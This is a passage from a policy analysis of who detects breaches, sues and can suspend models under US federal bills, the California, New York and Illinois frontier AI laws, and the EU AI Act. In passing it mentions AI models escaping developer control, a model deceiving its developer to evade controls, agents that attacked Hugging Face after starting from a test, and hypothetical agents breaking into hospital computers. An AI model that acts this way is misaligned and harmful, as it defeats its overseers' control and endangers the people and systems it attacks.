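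The Under Secretary can revoke a verifier's licence, the strongest sanction the office could impose on its own. Revocation would hurt the verifier more than the developer. Verifiers must report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

A verifier may also refer breaches of section 5 directly to the Attorney General and every participating state. The Under Secretary cannot block the referral, so a state may learn of a breach that federal officials would rather ignore. However, section 5 mainly covers a developer's duties to its verifier, and the deadline for incident reports is in section 4. A verifier that found the engineers' messages from day 0 could describe them in its next report to the Under Secretary, but it would have no clear authority to send them to the Attorney General. If it did, the developer could accuse it of breaking its confidentiality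 terms. Extending the referral power to breaches of section 4 would solve this.

Developers choose their own verifiers, who may hesitate to report a client to government lawyers. The bill partly addresses this by putting a verifier's licence at risk if models it approved turn out to be unsafe, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. This encourages candid reports, but a verifier could write one without ever referring the developer to those lawyers.

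The June draft required verifiers to refer any matter involving imminent catastrophic risk to the federal and state attorneys general, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier must instead alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can act faster than a court, but the states are no longer guaranteed a warning.

### How a state could sue

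A state attorney general must opt in before suing. One opt-in covers developers' incident reports and another covers verifiers' reports and referrals, and each brings the right to sue over breaches of the matching section. Both depend on regulations from the Under Secretary. The bill sets a 180-day deadline for several other sets of regulations, but provides only that the Under Secretary "may" issue these. An administration that wanted to keep the states out could choose not to issue them, and developers would then argue that no state had validly opted in.

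Once it has opted in, a state can seek the same penalties and injunctions as the Attorney General. It has to give notice before filing, but the bill sets no minimum period, so an hour might be enough. A state that cannot give notice in time may send it on the day it files. The Attorney General can then intervene, be heard on any issue and appeal. States would not have to wait 45 days, as the FTC does. If the department ignored the late-report case, California could sue.

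Two further rules favour the federal government. While a suit by the Attorney General is pending, no state may sue the same defendant for the same violation. If a state sues first and the Attorney General then sues over the same violation, the court must stay (pause) the state's claim. The stay ends if the federal claim is dismissed "without a binding resolution on the merits".

The section 4 version of the first rule mistakenly refers to a suit that the Attorney General brings "under subparagraph (A)", which covers suits by states. Read literally, the rule would never apply. The matching rule in section 5 has the right reference, and a judge would probably correct the mistake, but a state could spend months arguing that it was free to sue. Trahan can easily fix the error, since she is already rewriting the bill.

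### A weak federal suit against a strong state one

Suppose California sues for the full $30 million on day 60, alleging that the developer had a reasonable belief on day 0. On day 90, the U.S. Attorney General files a suit alleging that the belief began on day 20, which cuts the maximum to $10 million. California's lawyers would argue that the bill treats each day of delay as a separate violation, so the federal suit covers only the last ten days and the state can still seek $20 million for the other 20.

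The developer has a good argument in reply that the late report is a single violation. The bill counts each day separately only "for purposes of this paragraph", and that paragraph sets the size of the penalty. The rules on state suits are in a different paragraph, where "violation" could mean the late report as a whole. If the judge agreed, the federal suit would stop California's entire claim.

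The Attorney General might then settle for $5 million and agree to dismiss the case permanently. Courts usually treat a permanent dismissal as a final decision on the merits, so the stay would probably not end. The bill would give California no right to join the federal case or object to the settlement. A stalled federal suit would also block the state, because the bill does not require the Attorney General to pursue it diligently. The bill also sets no deadline for filing the federal suit, so the Attorney General could wait until the week before California's trial.

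So a weak federal suit could block a strong state one, which would give an administration a way to protect a developer. But the administration would have to publicly file a complaint that named a breach and a sum, and could not simply leave a referral unanswered.

Some rule of this kind is necessary because a developer could otherwise face the same $30 million claim from the Attorney General and several states at once. Congress could make the rule harder to abuse by lifting the stay if the federal case made no progress for six months, letting the state object to a settlement before the judge approved it, and defining the violation as each day of delay for every purpose.

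Section 9 would stop states from enforcing laws that impose new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but states could still sue under laws that do not single out AI developers. California's suit against OpenAI, which rests on public nuisance and unfair competition, would probably survive, and a federal suit under the FRONTIER Act would not automatically pause it. But a state would find it harder to prove that a late incident report was a public nuisance than to prove that the developer missed a reporting deadline.

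The sponsors wanted a single national standard. Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, praised the bill in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte for replacing a patchwork of state rules with uniform ones. According to the research institute LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would back a bill that overrode state AI laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued at a December panel that inconsistent state rules hurt small companies most. That argument is weaker here, because the section 9 rules concern frontier risks and the bill's own duties apply only to companies that train the largest models.

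In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze on state AI laws in the Great American AI Act, warning that companies would use it in court against state measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's override of state laws covers a narrower subject but has no end date. In return, state attorneys general can enforce the federal law, though the U.S. Attorney General can suspend that right in individual cases by filing a lawsuit.

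### Emergency orders

Section 8 lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model without going to court if the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a weapon, the model escaping control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need that official's agreement.

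If AI agents were breaking into hospital computers and threatening that many patients, the Secretary could serve a provisional order the same evening, and it would bind the developer as soon as it arrived. Developers normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both steps by explaining in writing why there is no time for them.

A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, which the Commerce Department itself conducts, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it for 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal. Final orders are public, while provisional orders go only to congressional committees, within three days.

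No court may review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the bill, is unconstitutional. This exception may not cover a developer that accepts the law but says the Secretary used it to punish criticism, which is roughly what Anthropic argued in its dispute with the Pentagon. If the Secretary lets the provisional order expire, a developer could lose 45 days of business without a judge considering whether the risk was real. The bill does prevent the Secretary from issuing successive provisional orders without materially different facts.

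The Secretary can suspend a model but cannot enforce the suspension. If the developer keeps the model running, only the Attorney General can sue, in the federal trial court in Washington, for up to $10 million a day. Once the Attorney General proves a violation, the judge must order compliance, even without the usual proof that waiting would cause irreparable harm. People who wilfully defy an order face up to ten years in prison. States have no role in enforcing these orders.

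An Attorney General who disagreed with the Secretary could decline to sue. A developer that defied the suspension would still take a bigger risk than a telephone company that ignores an FCC penalty, because the suspension is binding from the start. Five days of defiance could cost the developer $50 million, and a later Attorney General might well sue to collect it.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to suspend a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would restrict actions like the one in June 2026, when a Commerce Department letter about export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the administration had effectively forced the shutdown without explaining it publicly. Under the bill, a developer could ask the Washington court to declare such an action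 unenforceable.

However, the clause applies only when the risk is at least a substantial part of the official's reason. An official who cited only the export rules behind the June letter could claim that section 8 did not apply, and the developer would have to persuade a judge that the real reason was different.

Some readers think the threshold for an order is too high. The LessWrong essay *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that the government would learn a great deal but could act only on large events. A developer that lost control of a model would have to report it even if nobody was harmed. If it reported on time and the danger fell short of 50 casualties or $1 billion, the Secretary could not suspend the model. The Attorney General could not sue over late reporting, but might still sue if the developer had failed to follow its own safety framework.

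### Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act

Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, that would require a judge to approve every suspension of a model. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico story of October 16, reports that the Commerce Department could ask the federal trial court in Washington to halt a model. No other department, agency or officer could suspend one. The bill's casualty and damage thresholds match the FRONTIER Act's, but it covers fewer dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control.

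Anthropic has not published the draft, and it is unclear from press accounts whose lawyers would appear before the judge. If the draft only authorizes Commerce to ask a court for an order, Justice Department lawyers would conduct the case under section 516, and the Attorney General could refuse to file it. Commerce could sue without the Justice Department only if the draft authorized Commerce's own lawyers to appear in court, as the National Labor Relations Board's statute does for the Board's lawyers.

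A suspension might then need consent from Commerce, the Justice Department and a judge. At the error rates in the earlier illustration, requiring all three would block 49 percent of justified suspensions and allow 0.1 percent of unjustified ones. Leaving the decision to the Commerce Secretary alone, as under the FRONTIER Act, would block 20 percent of justified suspensions and allow 10 percent of unjustified ones. The real differences are probably smaller, because two of the three answer to the same president, but requiring more consents would still block more suspensions of both kinds.

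Anthropic's approach could prevent a mistaken order from doing great damage before anyone corrects it. A judge who had to approve the June shutdown first would at least have asked to see the evidence. But requiring approval would also delay justified orders. If the agents broke into 20 hospitals a day and the judge needed three days to read the evidence, they would break into 60 more during that time. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary suspend a model for 72 hours and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer.

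Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to Reuters. Anthropic's preference for a judge is unsurprising, since the company would be subject to the law and has recent experience of a suspension, but that does not make the preference wrong. The draft would also override state rules on public risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

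### The Senate talks and other proposals

In September Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to take reasonable steps against catastrophic risks, known as a duty of care. The government could block an unsafe model and the company could challenge the decision in federal court, but the negotiators had not agreed on how much power officials would have, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof of reasonable care and send in government auditors, Reuters reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

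A duty of care would make the choice of enforcer more important. A late report is easy to identify, but nobody yet knows what reasonable care means for a frontier model. Courts would work that out from the first few lawsuits, so whoever chose those lawsuits would largely determine the standard. If the Justice Department chose them, the Commerce Department's engineers might have little influence over a question they understood better.

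Advocacy groups have focused on what the government should be able to require. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, joined the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and other groups in a letter asking the Senate for binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal law that lets states add stricter rules. The groups call for "enforceable" standards but do not say who should enforce them. If Congress followed the letter exactly and left lawsuits to the Attorney General, the Attorney General would decide how strictly to enforce the standards.

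Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The campaign groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and ControlAI support it. The bill would require developers to be able to shut their models down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). They would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve model weights and other records for investigators, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. Preserving these records would help whoever sued, because the model involved in an incident would still exist at trial.

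Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote a model statute that treats state rules on how developers design, train and release models as a burden on interstate commerce. It limits transparency duties to the largest developers. It would preserve state authority over how people use AI, along with state consumer protection, contract and criminal law. State attorneys general could therefore still enforce roughly the same general laws as under section 9 of the FRONTIER Act.

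An older Senate bill would rely less on lawsuits. In 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, and face daily fines if they did not, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. When the law forbids release until a test is complete, officials can keep a model off the market without suing, though they would still need someone to sue a developer that released it anyway.

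### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote in December. But LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first. Anthropic's proposal was still "an early, private draft" in November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

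The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules, and the Democratic majorities are too small to override a veto on their own.

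Trahan's outline of November 19 would let state laws survive if they protect the public more than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of that month, so the rules on who sues could still change. If they stayed the same, a state could sue over a late report under its own stricter statute, and a weak federal suit would not automatically pause the case. Developers would probably argue that the state's law was not more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide that. Unless the bill names someone else, the judge hearing the state's case would decide.

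The table leaves out the June draft, whose frontier safety provisions the FRONTIER Act replaced, and the proposals whose enforcement rules are too vague to compare.

| Proposal | Who detects a breach or danger | Who sues | Who can block a suit or suspension | Who can suspend a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary breaches | The Under Secretary, auditors and licensed verifiers | The Attorney General or a participating state | The Attorney General can block a state by suing first or later; the Under Secretary might by not writing the opt-in rules | Nobody on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, except under section 8 |
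| FRONTIER Act, emergencies | Verifiers and the Commerce Department | The Attorney General, if the developer disobeys | The Commerce Secretary by not issuing an order; the Attorney General by not enforcing it | The Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act | Registered evaluators and the Commerce Department | Commerce makes the request, probably through Justice Department lawyers | Commerce, the judge and probably the Attorney General | A federal judge in Washington |
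| Senate talks, as of September | The Commerce Department and government auditors | Undecided | A federal court, if the company challenges the decision | The government, with details undecided |

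## Who sues under the California, New York and Illinois laws

Three states have passed frontier safety laws, and all three leave the main penalty suits to an elected attorney general. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) followed in December. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026, that aligned the New York law with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first of the three to require independent safety audits.

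The terms below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
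| Deadline for a report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| Who may sue for the main penalties | The attorney general only | The attorney general | The attorney general only |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
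| Must the agency refer cases? | No, but it may share reports | No, but it must consider sending reports to the attorney general | No, but the attorney general receives incident reports directly |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, which all three laws define as having more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report serious incidents, but the penalty sections do not cover them if they report late.

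Those sections allow only monetary remedies. An attorney general who wants an injunction has to rely on other laws, as Bonta did in his suit against OpenAI. All three statutes leave those other laws in place. New York's FAIR Business Practices Act now lets the state's attorney general sue over "unfair" and "abusive" practices as well as deceptive ones, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment*.

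### How a report reaches the attorney general

An earlier version of California's bill would have had the attorney general both run the incident reporting system and bring lawsuits, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The legislature moved the reporting system to the Office of Emergency Services but left the lawsuits with the attorney general. It also dropped a plan to send the attorney general summaries of outside audits starting in 2030.

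California's attorney general may not know that a report was late, because the Office of Emergency Services can pass reports to "appropriate state agencies" but does not have to, and incident reports are exempt from public records requests. An employee could tell the attorney general, since SB 53 protects staff responsible for addressing safety incidents who report a breach to that office.

New York's office must consider sending a report to the attorney general, but it may decide not to, and the statute does not require it to give reasons. Illinois requires no such decision for incident reports, because developers must send them to both offices and both must review them.

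The governor appoints the heads of the agencies that receive the reports, so a governor who wanted to protect a developer could press the agency in California or New York to withhold a report from the attorney general. The attorney general could still sue, but would first have to learn of the breach from someone else. If the agency were the only source, a lawsuit would in effect need the consent of both offices. At the error rates in the earlier illustration, that would block 36 percent of justified suits, compared with 20 percent in Illinois, where the attorney general can see the report without anyone's help.

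The agencies cannot bring the main suits, but they have some influence over enforcement. After a hearing, the AI office of New York's financial regulator can fine a developer $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement or for failing to correct false information in one. Illinois's agency has the same power. Neither can fine a developer for a late incident report. Davis Wright Tremaine accurately describes the New York regulator's rulemaking authority as broad, but overstates its enforcement authority by describing it the same way.

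New York's power to write rules matters more. The office can adopt regulations to implement the act and may require further information after an incident. It could probably define "reasonable belief", and the attorney general would then sue under that definition. California's Office of Emergency Services has the narrower power to let developers meet a designated federal reporting standard instead of the state's. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then breaks it violates the California law, so the attorney general could sue under that law.

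### An attorney general whom the governor cannot dismiss

Voters in all three states elect the attorney general separately from the governor. None of the frontier laws lets the governor or the reporting agency order a suit, veto one or approve a settlement. California's constitution makes the attorney general the chief law officer "subject to the powers and duties of the Governor", so a governor might claim some say in a dispute, but cannot dismiss the attorney general for refusing to comply.

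This makes an elected attorney general more independent of the chief executive than any federal AI regulator could be after *Trump v. Slaughter*. If a governor had persuaded a developer to build a data centre in the state, the attorney general could still sue the developer. Voters would also know whom to blame for a bad suit, which is harder to tell when a regulator and a law department each say the other made the decision.

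An attorney general who need not please the governor still has to please voters and raise campaign money. Eliot Spitzer and Andrew Cuomo both went from attorney general of New York to governor, and a well-known suit against a large company helps in such a campaign much more than a dispute over which day an engineer recognised an incident. An ambitious attorney general might pursue a weak case against an unpopular developer and ignore a strong but little-known case. Developers and their investors can also give money to the attorney general's campaign or to an opponent's.

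Bonta's quick suit against OpenAI is consistent with both views. The attack was international news, so the suit is weak evidence of how he would treat a breach that got little publicity.

Illinois also gives its attorney general a financial incentive, because penalties under its act go into a fund for the attorney general's court-ordered and voluntary compliance payments rather than to the agency that reviews the incidents. The penalties are too small to matter much to a large office, but they could still make a quick settlement for money more attractive than a long case about what the statute means.

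The three attorneys general can also disagree with each other, even if their laws are similar enough to form a de facto national standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues. None of them has to consult the others before choosing an argument, and New York's courts do not have to follow Illinois's reading of "reasonable belief". Once all three laws are in force, a developer that reports one incident late could face three suits, with a combined maximum penalty of $3 million if it had no earlier violations.

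### The late report in New York

New York's 72-hour deadline matches the one in the late-report case. Suppose the incident happens after the act takes effect and the developer has no earlier violations. Its report reaches the office in the Department of Financial Services on day 33. The office reviews it and on day 75 sends it to the attorney general, who demands the incident logs on day 85. If the logs take 50 days to arrive and the lawyers need another 60 to prepare, as in the earlier examples, the attorney general files the complaint on day 195. That is 105 days earlier than under central control, but only because the office chose to refer the report.

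The parties would still dispute whether the clock started on day 0 or day 20. The statute gives the developer 72 hours to report, counted from either its "determination" that an incident occurred or the point when it learned enough to form a reasonable belief that one had. The developer would say that its determination came on day 20 and that meeting either deadline is enough. The attorney general would reply that a developer cannot extend the deadline by putting off its determination.

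The developer loses either way, because a report on day 33 is ten days late even by the developer's own account. The maximum penalty is $1 million in both cases, but the date could affect how much of that the judge imposes, because the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

An attorney general might try to count each late day as a separate violation, but a judge would probably treat the late report as one violation. The legislature wrote "for each day" into the section on missing disclosure statements and left it out of the section on late incident reports, and a judge would probably conclude that the omission was deliberate. Thirty violations would cost up to $88 million, with up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other 29.

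A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe it. The developer might pay in full to avoid a trial, or the attorney general might decide the case is not worth six months of a lawyer's time. Either choice would leave the meaning of "reasonable belief" undecided for the next, more serious incident.

In California, the date of discovery would decide the case, because a developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovered the incident on day 0, a report on day 33 is 18 days late. If it discovered the incident on day 20, the deadline is day 35 and the same report is two days early. The attorney general would therefore have no case without proof of what the engineers understood on day 0.

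### Technical help for the litigator

To prove the technical case to a judge, the attorney general needs people who can read incident logs, but the state laws mostly fund such people at the agency. Large frontier developers in New York and Illinois must cover the agency's costs of administering the law, in proportional shares. The attorney general gets none of these fees, and neither statute requires the agency to lend its engineers for a trial. A legislature could fix this by adding one sentence that requires the agency to supply technical staff and witnesses when the attorney general asks for them.

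The laws are also hard to enforce in court because developers write much of the standard themselves. A large developer breaks the law if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules. If a framework promises, for example, that the company will add safeguards once a model passes a certain test of dangerous capability, the attorney general has to prove both that the model passed the test and that the safeguards fell short, in a dispute over a document that the defendant's own engineers drafted.

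In early 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was setting up an AI oversight unit whose lawyers and technical staff could stay from one case to the next. His office was also investigating xAI, whose chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people without their consent. That investigation gives the office practice in demanding records from an AI company. It is weaker preparation for a case about a safety framework, because anyone can see what is wrong with such an image, but deciding whether a report was late depends on what a few engineers inferred from a log.

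A state can also rely on private experts. In Illinois, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and send a redacted copy of the audit report to the attorney general. The auditor must describe any material departure from the rules on frameworks and transparency and explain the reasons for it, which could save the attorney general months of work. However, the required audit covers only section 10 of the act, and the duty to report incidents is in section 15. An auditor could therefore check whether the developer had followed its own procedures for handling incidents without checking whether it had reported them to the state on time.

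California has considered similar help in two other bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems, and given certified developers a stronger defence in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. Those versions would have produced more evidence about developers and their auditors, but the attorney general would have remained the only one who could sue for penalties under SB 53. Changing that would require the legislature to amend the law's penalty section.

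SB 813 might also have made the attorney general reluctant to sue over a model that an approved certifier had certified, since the suit would suggest that the attorney general was wrong to approve that certifier.

### Daily penalties in RAISE Act 2.0

New York lawmakers have proposed a successor, known as RAISE Act 2.0, with much higher penalties. According to PYMNTS, a developer could owe up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. The bill would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. It would require annual outside safety audits and quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out, and a senior officer would have to certify the company's filings.

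If the attorney general kept the power to sue, the late-report case would be worth a trial. The maximum penalty would rise from $1 million to the $30 million of the original example, and it would again depend on the date of discovery. The certification could help the state, because an officer who had signed a filing that gave day 20 as the date of discovery would have to explain under oath what the company had done to check that date.

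Higher penalties would also make the shortage of technical staff a bigger problem, because a developer that may simply pay a $1 million claim will hire experts to dispute every log entry if the claim is $30 million.

### The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force

The federal government may try to stop the state laws before attorneys general have used them much. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order's suggested arguments are that such laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations. Trump also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, a description that could fit parts of all three frontier laws.

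The argument that the state laws conflict with federal rules looks weakest. An executive order cannot displace a state statute by itself, and Congress has not passed a frontier safety law that would. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge similar to the interstate commerce argument, in a case about California's rules on pork from farms in other states. That argument still has some appeal, since a developer can hardly run a separate safety programme for each state. The First Amendment argument is probably the most serious one against the requirement to publish frameworks, because it makes companies describe their views on contested risks. It is less persuasive against a requirement to file a short, confidential incident report.

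Giving one official the sole power to sue makes these laws easier to block. A challenger usually asks the court to forbid the responsible official from enforcing the statute. In California, such an order against the attorney general would stop all penalty suits under SB 53 while it lasted, because nobody else can bring them. The attorney general's office would also have to defend the statute, possibly using the same few AI specialists it needs for enforcement.

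Even a threatened challenge could affect a settlement. A developer that expected the task force to sue soon might refuse to pay and wait, much as a telephone company may now do with an FCC penalty. With only $1 million at stake, waiting usually wouldn't be worth the legal fees, but it could be under RAISE Act 2.0.

### No known penalty cases

As of early December 2026, no federal suit against any of the three laws appears to be public, and Bonta does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53. The New York and Illinois attorneys general cannot seek penalties until their states' laws take effect in January 2027.

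The OpenAI case helps explain why SB 53 has seen so little use. The law recognises only a few kinds of critical safety incident, most of which involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The other kind is a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into computers, and they started from a test, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report the attack under SB 53. Bonta could still have asked whether the company had followed its own framework.

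The absence of cases could mean that developers are complying, that no qualifying incident has occurred, or that the Office of Emergency Services has received a late report and not shared it. From January 2027, the office must publish yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming developers. The statute does not require the office to disclose how many reports arrived late or how many it sent to the attorney general.

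## Enforcement in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia

The European Commission, the EU's executive, receives incident reports, investigates the developer and can fine it without a judge's prior approval. A developer that disputes the fine has to go to court to have it overturned. In California and New York, by contrast, the agency that receives a late incident report may never tell the only official who can sue over it.

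The Commission began enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The rules cover all "general-purpose AI models", but companies must report serious incidents only for models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act.

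### From an information request to a fine

The European Commission usually starts by asking for documents. If the answers are inadequate, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand as much access to the model as the developer's own employees have, including access to its weights. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal which tests the officials ran.

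The Commission can then request measures, such as new safeguards or, at the extreme, withdrawal of the model. The developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to how companies settle EU competition cases.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer risks a fine if it intentionally or negligently does any of four things:

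- breaks the relevant rules of the Act;
- ignores a request for information or answers it misleadingly;
- fails to carry out a measure that the Commission requested;
- refuses access to a model for testing.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. Christoph describes a lower maximum of 1 percent for withholding information or access, but Article 101 does not contain one.

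Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer also gets the documents that the findings mention, with secrets redacted. Normally only named lawyers and experts who are not the developer's employees may see the unredacted file. An American regulator could use the same method to let a defendant answer evidence about another company's security.

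The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each information request restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time in court. If the Commission opens a fine case and then drops it, it must close the case by formal decision.

Under the EU treaties, the Commission can enforce a fine without first suing, and a legal challenge does not suspend the fine unless the court orders it. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer that ignored a Commission fine would face collection through the national courts, whereas a telephone company in the United States can ignore an FCC penalty and wait to be sued.

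### Who decides inside the Commission

The AI Act gives the enforcement powers to the European Commission and tells it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal existence, though news reports often say that it can fine developers. It belongs to the department for communications networks and follows that department's annual management plan, according to Hunton's *European Commission to Establish AI Office*. An essay on the Future of Life Institute's site complains that negotiators added the term "AI Office" late and spread it through the text, which caused "legal confusion" at best.

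*Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3080* (2024) sets out how the European Commission makes decisions. A commissioner proposes a measure and the commissioners adopt it by majority, either at a meeting or in writing. Other departments with an interest normally have ten working days to comment beforehand, and silence counts as agreement. The Commission can delegate routine administrative acts to a single commissioner or a senior official. An information request might count as routine, but a nine-figure fine on a leading developer probably would not.

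The Commission's Legal Service checks every important draft and is the only department that may represent the Commission in court. The commissioners normally need its approval to start a written procedure for adopting a fine, though they can override it by agreeing on the fine at a meeting. The AI Office's lawyers could therefore write the whole case against a developer without being allowed to argue it in court.

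The AI Office is in much the same position as an American regulator under central control. It investigates and drafts proposals, but commissioners with wider responsibilities decide whether to act on them. If they accepted only one in four, developers would discount the Office's threats as they would a referral to the Justice Department. The EU does gain a single position in court, because the Commission's departments have to settle their differences before it acts.

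### The argument over independence

Critics can reasonably question whether politicians should decide these cases, because the commissioners also negotiate trade deals and promote European technology. Henna Virkkunen, who speaks for the Commission on the AI Act, is its executive vice-president for "tech sovereignty". She might be tempted to treat American developers harshly to help European ones. The commissioners might also drop a sound case because the United States had threatened tariffs. Their meetings are confidential, and the minutes that record their votes are classified, so outsiders might never learn why the commissioners rejected a proposed fine.

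Defenders of the arrangement can point out that commissioners may not take instructions from any government. The Commission's president can make a commissioner resign, but still needs a majority to adopt a fine. The Commission has also been willing to penalise powerful American companies. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under another digital law, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Christoph adds that leaving enforcement of the EU's data protection law to 27 national authorities has slowed it. A separate EU agency might be better insulated from politics, but EU case law limits how much discretion legislators can give such agencies.

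The defence is strongest when the Commission fines a developer unfairly, because judges can then examine the whole decision and change the amount. It is much weaker when the Commission does nothing. The Act lets some outsiders apply pressure, but none of them can force the Commission to impose a fine. A panel of independent scientists can warn the AI Office about a dangerous model, and the office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer. If a complaint leads to proceedings over a fine, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing them.

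A shortage of staff may matter more than political pressure. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### The first formal steps

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One group asked about security, outside testing and monitoring models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other group went to more than 30 companies that had not published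 summaries of their training data.

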